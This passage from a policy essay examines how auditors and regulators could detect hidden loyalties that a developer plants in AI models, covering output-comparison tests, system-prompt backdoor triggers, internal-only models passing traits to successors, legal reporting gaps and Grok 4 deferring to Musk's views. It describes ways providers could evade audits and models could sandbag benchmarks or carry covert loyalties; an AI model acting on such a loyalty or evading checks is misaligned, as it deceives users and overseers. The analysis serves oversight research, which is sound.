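They also found that further training changes a model's answers even on unrelated subjects. After a single pass through 1,000 training examples, the test distinguished the retrained model from the original more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. So if Halden trained its model further after the review, a reviewer that had saved enough answers might notice, but it wouldn't know whether Halden had planted a loyalty or made a harmless change, such as improving the model's grammar.

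The test is less reliable against a company that expects it. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When the compressed model supplied 20% of them, the test did no better than chance. They also warn that a provider could recognise standard test questions and send only those to the original. Some services report the probability the model gave each token, which is a much stronger signal than the text alone. But using these probabilities requires a reference copy of the model, and a company can stop reporting them.

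Honest companies can also trigger false alarms, because they use different settings and system prompts. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies address this by scoring how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. They then adjust for any shift that affects the whole batch, which they assume comes from a change of settings, and count the answers that still look odd. An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes of computing.

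On 26 honest services, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never caught the substitution. This failure is worrying because a reviewer comparing two checkpoints from one developer is in a similar situation.

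Gao and colleagues' test requires the reviewer to have saved answers from the model it reviewed. *API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, which a government tester may not have. With either test, only a detected difference means much. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, warns against treating a pass on Gao and colleagues' test as certification, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

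Output comparison is still the most ready to use of the three methods, because a reviewer can run it today without new hardware. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors develop statistical signatures for comparing outputs from the second of their assurance levels upwards. In January 2026 they wrote that current practice reached at most the first level, at which auditors largely trust what the company tells them.

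### The same weights with a new system prompt

Suppose Halden's model contains a loyalty that a specific phrase activates. The reviewers have the right weights but don't find the loyalty, and they record the weights' hash. After the release, Halden adds the phrase to the system prompt for the transport ministry and changes nothing else, so the hash still matches. Banerjee and Aarne note in a footnote that a malicious system prompt could contain a backdoor's password.

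| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Passes | The file is identical |
| Attestation of the weights and software only | Passes | The system prompt is outside what the chip measures |
| Attestation that includes the system prompt | Fails | The new prompt has a different hash |
| Comparison of answers from the public service | Passes | Only the ministry's prompt has changed |
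| Comparison of answers from the ministry's service | Uncertain | The result depends on the questions and on how the test treats prompt changes |

Only the design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reliably detects the change, because each signed proof covers the system prompt as well as the weights and the customer's input. But companies often revise their prompts for good reasons, and a prompt that includes the date would have a new hash every day. A reviewer would need to read each new prompt and understand why it had changed, and might mistake an activating phrase for an ordinary product name.

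In the case in the table's last row, Gao and colleagues' test might detect that the ministry's answers had shifted. *API-TAIL* is more likely to miss the shift because, by design, it treats a changed default prompt as legitimate. That is sensible for a test meant to catch providers that substitute cheaper models.

Reviewers should therefore record the whole configuration, not just the hash. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) recommends saving a service's declared settings at launch as a baseline, since settings belong to a deployment and not to the weights. In one flagship model the paper examined, the maximum amount of text the model could handle at once grew from 1,048,576 tokens in the preview to 1,310,720 in production. That change was public and harmless, but a company doesn't usually announce a new system prompt for one customer.

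### What a matching version can't show

Even a good comparison of ordinary answers would probably miss a narrow loyalty, because the loyalty rarely affects them. If Halden's loyalty affects one in 10,000 ordinary requests, the chance that a sample of 200 includes no affected requests is 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 98%. With a sample of 10,000, it is still about 37%.

A larger sample might not help much, because these tests look for unusual text. When the model leaves the paving firm's fines out of a summary, the text is still fluent and looks like its other summaries. A reviewer who didn't know about the fines wouldn't notice the omission. Further training also leaves traces elsewhere in the model's answers. These are more promising, but they are useful only if Halden planted the loyalty after the reviewers took their reference sample.

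If Halden planted the loyalty earlier, the reference sample and the hash both come from the loyal model. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own prototype, which ties a deployed model to a verified file but can't explain why the model behaves as it does. Halden's model would pass every identity check, giving the ministry strong evidence that it was using the model the reviewers had cleared but no sign of the loyalty.

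These checks would still make Halden's task harder, because it could release a model as reviewed only if the reviewers had had a chance to examine that model. The checks would not cover models that never leave the company.

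## Models used only inside the company

Suppose a developer called Halden sells one model, which reviewers test before release, and has a stronger research model that only its staff use. The research model writes most of the company's code, runs experiments and produces training examples for the model Halden sells. Halden doesn't plan to release the research model, so nothing triggers a pre-deployment review.

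In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) trace this gap to rules designed for ordinary products, based on the assumption that risks begin when a company puts a product on the market. Once a model is on the market, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors may notice problems even if the company says nothing. Outsiders can't reliably tell whether an internal model exists, let alone what it can do or what the company uses it for.

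Internal models also tend to have fewer restrictions. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or launch training runs. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite the model's instructions. Without release dates, a company can keep training the model and split it into variants for different teams, so a reviewer who saw it in January might find a different model in March.

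### How a loyalty could spread

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned or compromised internal model could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison its successors' training data. Suppose Halden's research model favours the chief executive. It writes some of the examples used to train the product to give advice, grades the product's answers, and slants both slightly in the executive's favour. Reviewers testing the product might notice the slant, but they would not see the model that caused it. If Halden then used the same research model to help fix the product, the slant could come back.

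Internal models already do a lot of this work. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Amodei also said Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

One model can pass a trait to another through training data that never mentions the trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. When they trained a second model on the lists, it became fonder of owls too. The effect largely depended on the two models starting from the same weights. A company's internal model and its product may well share a starting point, since companies often build several models from one.

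A fondness for owls is much simpler than a loyalty, though, and the researchers arranged the transfer themselves. Forethought's scenario, in which each generation of models deliberately makes the next one loyal, is based on argument rather than experiment, and it assumes AI systems that outperform top human experts. Forethought also points to "sleeper agents", models that hid their goals until they could act on them. Those experiments showed that a model can conceal a goal, but they did not show that it can pass the goal on to another model. It is still conjecture whether a broad loyalty would survive several generations of training, because each round could weaken or distort it.

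A research model can also plant a hidden loyalty in another model without having one itself. If Halden's research model is helpful-only, the chief executive can tell it to plant the loyalty. A reviewer could then test the research model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the evidence would be in the instructions it received and the changes it made. A review of internal models therefore has to cover how the company used them.

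### How large the gap is

In 2026, leading developers had stronger models than the public could use. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In early September, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model was so capable that it needed more safety measures before launch, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", according to a company statement quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic also reported that staff using a preview of Mythos were on average four times as productive.

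The best-described case is an OpenAI model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI credited the model's mathematical work with leading to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from what it had learned, and then restored limited access.

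There is clearly a gap between when staff first use a model and when an outsider first tests it, but its length is unknown because companies rarely publish both dates. OpenAI's staff were using its long-running model before 20 July, but the date of any outside test does not appear to be public. Anthropic's phrase "later stages" is too vague to date the start of internal use of Mythos. METR got access to GPT-4.5, an older model, only a week before release, but that doesn't show how long OpenAI's staff had already been using it.

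According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), far less is known about how developers decide to deploy a model internally than about how they decide to release one.

### What reaches these models now

According to NIST, CAISI had evaluated unreleased models by May 2026, which shows that voluntary agreements can give outside testers access to models before release. But NIST did not disclose which models these were, whether company staff were already using them, or whether the developers planned to release them soon. If CAISI receives a model two weeks before launch, that model may already have helped to train its successor.

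Outsiders have also examined the systems that monitor internal models. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. That kind of access would help an investigator, but a monitoring system built to catch rogue models might not flag a model carrying out the chief executive's wishes.

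OpenAI has added its own review before staff use a model outside the research environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model follows intended behaviour and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Staff can then use the model with access to the internet and company systems. EconoTimes mentions outside testing only in connection with public release.

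This review is well timed because it comes before the model can do much work on its successors. It should also help against a loyalty planted by a rogue engineer. But it tests for "intended behaviour", and at a company like Halden the leaders intend the loyalty. They could leave the loyalty out of the written specification and still decide who conducts the review and what happens to its findings.

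### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal directly with internal use. The first is California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies that sign it a way to comply with parts of the EU AI Act.

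| Rules | Duty on internal use | Who receives the information | Does anyone outside have to test the internal model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| RAISE Act | Send a "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of models, normally every three months | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No |
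| EU Code | Assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used" | European regulators, who get the detailed description only once the company places the model on the market | Kwon and Casper identify no such duty for a model that stays inside |

In both state laws, the duties on internal use apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. The framework must cover how they review their risk assessments when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out, so a company can argue that its research model is still an experiment and not in extensive use.

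Officials receive summaries, not the test results behind them. New York and California both keep the summaries confidential and exempt them from public-records laws. New York's office may forward them to other government bodies, which could in principle include CAISI. California's equivalent clause covers incident reports and reports from employees but doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

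The laws' definitions are a more serious obstacle to finding hidden loyalties. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that secretly serves Halden's chief executive might evade its users' control, but a few skewed policy memos would cause far less harm than the threshold requires. Halden could therefore send California an accurate summary every quarter without mentioning the loyalty.

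The rules for reporting critical safety incidents have a similar gap. Companies must report, among other incidents, a model using deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls. If the developer's own leaders ordered the deception, the model would mainly be deceiving customers, reviewers and perhaps the company's other staff, so this rule may not cover it.

The laws could still help indirectly. Both prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California also requires an anonymous reporting channel and protects certain employees who work on safety incidents, while New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, according to Kwon and Casper. A safety engineer at Halden who noticed strange training examples would therefore be better placed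 to report them in California, if the law covered the concern.

The European rules formally have broader coverage. Kwon and Casper argue that the AI Act probably applies to most internal models that companies use in the EU, because it covers systems put into service "for own use". But for a model that never reaches the market, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The company must submit the detailed report, with evaluation results, only when it places the model on the market. Companies also judge for themselves whether a change to a model is large enough to require a new assessment.

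### Earlier triggers for a review

Regulators could instead require a review when a company starts relying on a model internally. Kwon and Casper suggest checking whether the company depends on the model's work, whether the model has access to sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Charnock and colleagues offer a list of "privileged tasks" that would suit this purpose, including AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems used to build them. A loyalty could spread through these tasks, so this trigger fits the problem better than the others. However, regulators would depend on Halden to report that its research model had started doing them. There may also be no clear starting date, since staff can move gradually from trying a model out to relying on it.

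A capability threshold would require a review once a model scored highly enough on chosen tests, whether or not the company planned to release it. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting results on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which measure AI research and software engineering, after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A score is easier to check than a description of how staff use a model, but someone outside the company has to run or verify the test, because Halden could otherwise report results from a weaker version or train the model to underperform. Kwon and Casper warn that thresholds need regular updating, and Charnock and colleagues note that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on these two benchmarks. A threshold would also miss weaker models, which can still contaminate training data.

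Regulators also can't ask about a model they don't know exists, a problem that a register of large training runs would address. Kwon and Casper show how this problem would affect the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. The bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights, but officials would first need to know which company to ask. New York's law requires large developers to register, and privately held ones must name anyone who owns at least 5% of the company. This could help an investigator identify possible principals, but the register doesn't list models or training runs.

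Companies could register each training run above a set size before it starts, listing its purpose and the models that helped prepare it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. A regulator that received this documentation would learn about the model well before its release.

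But a register of large runs would miss small ones. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six computing operations per weight for each token, so training a trillion-weight model on another ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The state laws count later training towards a model's total, but a total would not draw attention to one small run. Legal thresholds also affect what companies document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with such rules, depends on these thresholds, but its older Preparedness Framework does not.

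Regulators could also check where a company's computing power goes. Forethought recommends that developers share this information, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to it. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report what percentage of the computing they use to run models goes to internal ones, averaged over a month. Suppose Halden's chips perform 100 units of work in a month and its declared models account for 92. An auditor can ask what used the other eight. This could expose a heavily used model that Halden had left off its list, especially if the auditor compared Halden's figures with electricity use or bills from cloud providers. It would not expose the small training run in the last paragraph, because that run would use far less computing than the normal measurement error.

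These triggers work best together. A register and computing accounts would help an investigator establish which models exist, and the list of privileged tasks would help the investigator decide which to examine. The triggers would only bring the right model to a reviewer, since none of them includes a test for loyalty.

### Developers' objections

Developers' first objection is that disclosure could give away secrets. A list of internal models could reveal a new training run months before release, and figures on computing power could show rivals where a company is concentrating its research. Publishing such figures might speed up competition if rivals responded by putting more computing power into automated research. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can give detailed information to regulators or auditors under confidentiality agreements and publish only summaries, possibly after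 a delay. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have confidential arrangements of this kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps inspectors on site at nuclear plants.

Confidential reporting is a good answer to worries about competitors, but Halden's chief executive would have another reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't remove the risk that a regulator will find a company's internal practices concerning. That risk is the reason to require the reports when the goal is to detect hidden loyalties.

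The delay that review causes is a harder objection to answer. Demanding tests of AI agents take a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably, and a company that has to wait for a reviewer before its own staff can use a model may fall behind one that does not. But OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that a large developer can tolerate some delay. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models because they did not yet meet its safety standards. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI acknowledged the burden of its stronger evidence requirements but said they gave it more confidence to proceed.

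Reviews also don't have to stop all work. Kwon and Casper suggest continuous records, periodic inspections, and automated monitoring during normal use. A regulator could let Halden's staff use the research model for ordinary programming during the review, but not to help train other models. If the model had already contributed to a successor, the company would need a record of how, so that reviewers knew which later models to re-examine. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose how internal and public models are related, which would provide part of that record.

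The main practical difficulty is the number of experimental models. A laboratory may produce a huge number of checkpoints and variants, most of which staff test briefly and abandon. No government body could review them all, least of all CAISI on its current budget. But exempting anything a company calls research would also exempt Halden's research model.

Kwon and Casper mention a limit on cumulative use, which could help here. A company could run any model until the model had done a set amount of computing. After that, a review would be compulsory. This would exempt abandoned experiments but soon cover any model that staff relied on every day. The limit would be easier to verify than a company's account of a model's purpose, but it would be only a rough measure of risk, since a model can write a damaging set of training examples without much computing. A sensible rule would therefore also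 require a review before any model, however little used, could write training data for a product or grade the product's answers.

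## Which risks reviewers are asked to look for

Even if reviewers get every relevant version of Halden's model, including the one that only its staff use, they have to choose what to test for because they have time for only a few things. Both governments have given their institutes a list of priorities, and neither list includes loyalty to a developer.

### The official instructions

When the UK government renamed AISI on 14 February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, was "deeply concerned".

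Ten days later the technology secretary explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That scheme supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, so it seems unlikely to detect a model that protects its developer's chief executive.

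But in the letter, Kyle also told AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. AISI could reasonably treat a planted loyalty as a security risk from the model itself rather than as bias.

The American instructions come closer to describing a hidden loyalty, but only in the context of foreign adversaries. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that CAISI's evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI would also investigate malign foreign influence from "adversaries' AI systems". NIST's current web page for the center includes "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious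 behavior" in that task. The page also lists assessing the capabilities of American and foreign models among CAISI's tasks, but it mentions covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries.

None of this forbids CAISI from looking for loyalties in American models. Lutnick introduced his list with "such as", so its items are examples. CIO Dive quotes another part of the same statement, where he wanted to find threats "within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad". A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) is also broader and would require assessments of any "security vulnerability, flaw, or malign foreign activity" that results from AI systems. Only the last has to be foreign, so a loyalty that Halden planted in its own model could count as a flaw.

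Executive Order 14409 is much narrower than either mandate because its classified benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", according to the Federal Register text.

An American company such as Halden therefore benefits from a gap between the two institutes. Most of the tests AISI has published are of American models, but ministers have told it not to focus on bias. CAISI has instructions to look for covert behaviour in other countries' models.

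### What the published reviews tested

CAISI's published reviews of Chinese models show what its staff do in practice. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first large one, from September 2025. That December, CAISI reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Three more reviews followed in 2026: CAISI (2026) on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

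| Model | Published | What the testers measured | Any test of slant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, adoption | Yes, agreement with Chinese government narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, adoption | Yes, the same measure with more questions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | No |
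| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, resistance to hijacking, safeguards | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking | No |

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article that argues for testing Chinese models more thoroughly, claims that CAISI has found each new Chinese model to be more aligned with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) than the last. CAISI's three 2026 assessments in the table contain no measurement that could support this. The claim may rest on unpublished results, because the article's author worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department and describes CAISI findings on DeepSeek-R1 that were not released for months.

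A model that favoured one politician, or recommended its owner's products to every customer who asked, could easily have done well on most of these tests. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, models had to exploit flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, rewrite software tools in another programming language and answer graduate-level science questions. CAISI also checked whether instructions hidden in emails could hijack a model, and whether the model refused 30 plainly malicious hacking requests.

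The DeepSeek review asked American models political questions, but only to compare their answers with those of the Chinese models. If GPT-5 had been biased towards OpenAI or an American senator, its answers about Chinese government policy would not have revealed it.

CAISI has published reports on only some of its more than 40 evaluations, so it may have privately tested American models for hidden loyalties, though its mandate gives no particular reason to think so.

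### How CAISI measured agreement with Beijing

For the DeepSeek review, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It found that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, on one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

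Each question in the dataset concerns a subject on which the Chinese government has a position, and CAISI's staff flag the talking points that express it. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking defines the score as the average percentage of those talking points that a model agrees with. An answer that endorses one of a question's four flagged talking points, for example, would score 25%. CAISI asked the questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and compared Kimi with GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and two DeepSeek models.

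Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi's 26% and DeepSeek V3.1's 12% therefore don't show that Kimi was twice as slanted.

The measure worked because CAISI knew whose views to look for. The Chinese government states its positions publicly and often, so testers could write questions about them and recognise them in the answers, using ordinary survey methods. The choice of language also mattered, since a tester who asked Kimi only in Spanish would have found almost nothing.

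Reviewers can't tell from the score how the slant got there. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a study in Nature that put the same political questions to American models in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o, a pattern that human or automated raters could easily see by comparing the answers. The models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, which suggests that their training data included such material. The researchers couldn't test whether that material caused the difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training largely closed to outsiders. But when the researchers trained an openly available Llama model further on state-scripted news, its answers became more favourable to Beijing.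 Osmonbekov notes that the study doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies. Part of Kimi's higher score in Chinese may also come from state media in its training data. But American models seem to have been trained on such material too, and V3.1 still agreed with the talking points several times as often as they did, so the training data they have in common can't explain the whole gap.

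CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the slant it measured was in the model and not in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Where a model is hosted can affect the result. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. The version on DeepSeek's own service differed significantly from other companies' models, while the version hosted by Amazon did not differ significantly. CAISI still found a slant in the weights, perhaps because it checked for specific talking points and also asked in Chinese, where the slant was strongest.

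A score based on questions about China can also miss slants on other subjects. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country they were asked about.

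### Slants towards companies and politicians

Outside researchers have already applied similar methods to companies and political leaders. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's method doesn't require anyone to decide what the right answer is. They put the same questions to several companies' models, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how far the suspected model is from the others:

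deviation = average over all questions of [average distance between the suspected model's answer and each other model's answer]

A second AI model scores each answer for evasiveness, refusals and slanted framing. If the suspected model stands out on one subject but not on a control subject, a general difference in style probably doesn't explain it. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, stood out on China but not on controversial American issues.

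Arbabi and Kerschbaum then asked Meta's chatbot 50 questions on subjects that might embarrass Meta. Its answers differed clearly from those of the other models in nearly every category. Llama 4, the model underneath the chatbot, showed no significant difference when they ran the openly available version. A reviewer who tested only the weights would have missed the chatbot's different treatment of Meta. The method can't show whether Meta intended the difference or whether it was improper. It was designed to confirm a suspicion about a chosen subject, not to search for unknown slants.

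Comparing a model's responses to different kinds of claims can distinguish a slant from general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models help with information operations (organised campaigns to influence opinion). DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on harmless claims but only 18% of those based on claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models tested, compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied with 70% of requests based on harmless claims and 83% of those based on critical ones, so its refusals came from general caution about politics. Overall refusal rates alone might not have distinguished a cautious model from a censored one.

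Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested how ten commercial models treat different political leaders. According to Osmonbekov, it gave the models identical requests for political criticism in ten countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five protest flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but refused all five against Xi Jinping. Some models, such as Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests.

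Claude may have refused to criticise Xi because it was too cautious about speech laws abroad, not because it is loyal to him. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting a monarch in nearly all its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. The test still exposed a large difference in how models treated politicians, and the board could run it on commercial services without inspecting anyone's weights. A government institute could use the same test to check how models treat a developer's chief executive.

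### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

People outside xAI, Elon Musk's company, discovered the best-known case of a model deferring to its owner after the model's release. xAI introduced Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two days later, MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reported that the data scientist Jeremy Howard had asked Grok 4 about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch got similar results on other contested subjects, and the behaviour also appeared on questions about abortion and immigration.

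Grok could look up Elon Musk's views even when a question didn't mention him. Fast Company Middle East describes a test by the programmer Simon Willison in which Grok searched the social network X for Musk's statements about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Grok's visible reasoning included the sentence "Elon Musk's stance could provide context, given his influence." xAI launched the model without publishing a system card, the technical document that AI companies usually release with a new model.

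On 15 July xAI explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, "the model reasons that as an AI it doesn't have an opinion" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to xAI, Grok then looked for what the company or Musk might have said and tried to match that, because it had identified itself as xAI's model. The company changed Grok's system prompt and published the new text. In the revised prompt, xAI told Grok not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements and added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

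Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* quotes two other outsiders. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, thought Grok probably took a request for its opinion as a request for the opinion of xAI or Musk. Kellogg, of the software company Icertis, described the behaviour as "baked into the core of Grok" and couldn't tell how it got there. xAI's account fits what people saw, and nobody has produced evidence of a deliberate instruction, but outsiders had no training records to check the account against.

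Outsiders caught the behaviour within days mainly because Grok showed its searches. If training had given Grok Musk's opinions directly, it would not have needed to look them up, and Howard would have seen only an answer he might disagree with.

A reviewer could have found the problem before release by asking Grok a few dozen contested questions and counting how often it searched for its owner's views. Neither institute's published priorities would have prompted that test, and xAI's agreement with CAISI came later, in May 2026.

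### How many answers a small slant takes

Five flyer requests per leader were enough to show that Claude Sonnet 4 treated Trump and Xi differently. If it were equally likely to refuse a request for either leader, a split as extreme as five refusals to none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Subtler favouritism takes far more testing to detect.

Suppose testers ask Halden's model to choose between two accounting programs with equally good descriptions. The first program carries Halden's name in one group of questions and a comparable company's name in the other. The model picks that program 52% of the time when it carries Halden's name and 50% of the time when it carries the other company's.

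The usual formula for the number of answers in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.52 and 0.50. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the testers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The first part of the formula comes to 7.84, the part in square brackets to 0.4996, and the squared difference to 0.0004, so the testers need about 9,800 answers in each group.

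The number of answers needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. Detecting a preference of 60% would take about 385 answers per group, 55% about 1,560, and 51% about 39,000. A gap is easier to detect when the behaviour is rare. If each answer either echoes a talking point or doesn't, testers could distinguish DeepSeek V3.1's 12% in Chinese from an American model's 3% with about 130 answers from each.

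A two-point slant can still be worth a lot of money. If businesses used Halden's model for a million such choices a year, the slant would move about 20,000 of them to Halden.

Computing costs are not the main obstacle. The researchers behind *API-TAIL* paid less than $0.16 for 200 requests, and at that rate 19,600 answers would cost about $16. A frontier model that writes long answers could cost far more, but an institute could still afford it. Writing enough different questions is harder. If testers put 100 questions to the model 98 times each, they get 9,800 answers, but answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, those answers carry about as much information as 916 independent ones:

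9,800 / (1 + 97 × 0.1) ≈ 916

Using the same questions for both groups recovers some of the lost precision, unless Halden's name matters much more in some questions than in others.

Testers would also want to check more than one possible principal. If they tested separately for loyalty to 20 people and companies, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model favoured nobody. A standard correction divides the 5% by 20, but testers would then need about 18,700 answers per group to detect the same two-point preference, nearly twice as many as for a single principal.

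### Should the mandates be wider?

Governments have decent reasons for keeping these mandates narrow. Few people can test whether a frontier model would help someone build a bioweapon, and checking product recommendations for bias would leave them less time for that work. The harms also differ greatly, since a biological attack could kill thousands of people, while a biased shopping assistant mostly costs its users money.

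The more serious objection is that officials who measure whether a model's political opinions are acceptable may soon start telling developers which opinions to give it. Lutnick complained in his 2025 statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that worry applies to governments of any party. CAISI's test of Chinese models requires officials to decide which narratives are inaccurate or misleading. That may be fairly safe for questions about Tiananmen Square, but it would be alarming if the same officials graded answers about their own president.

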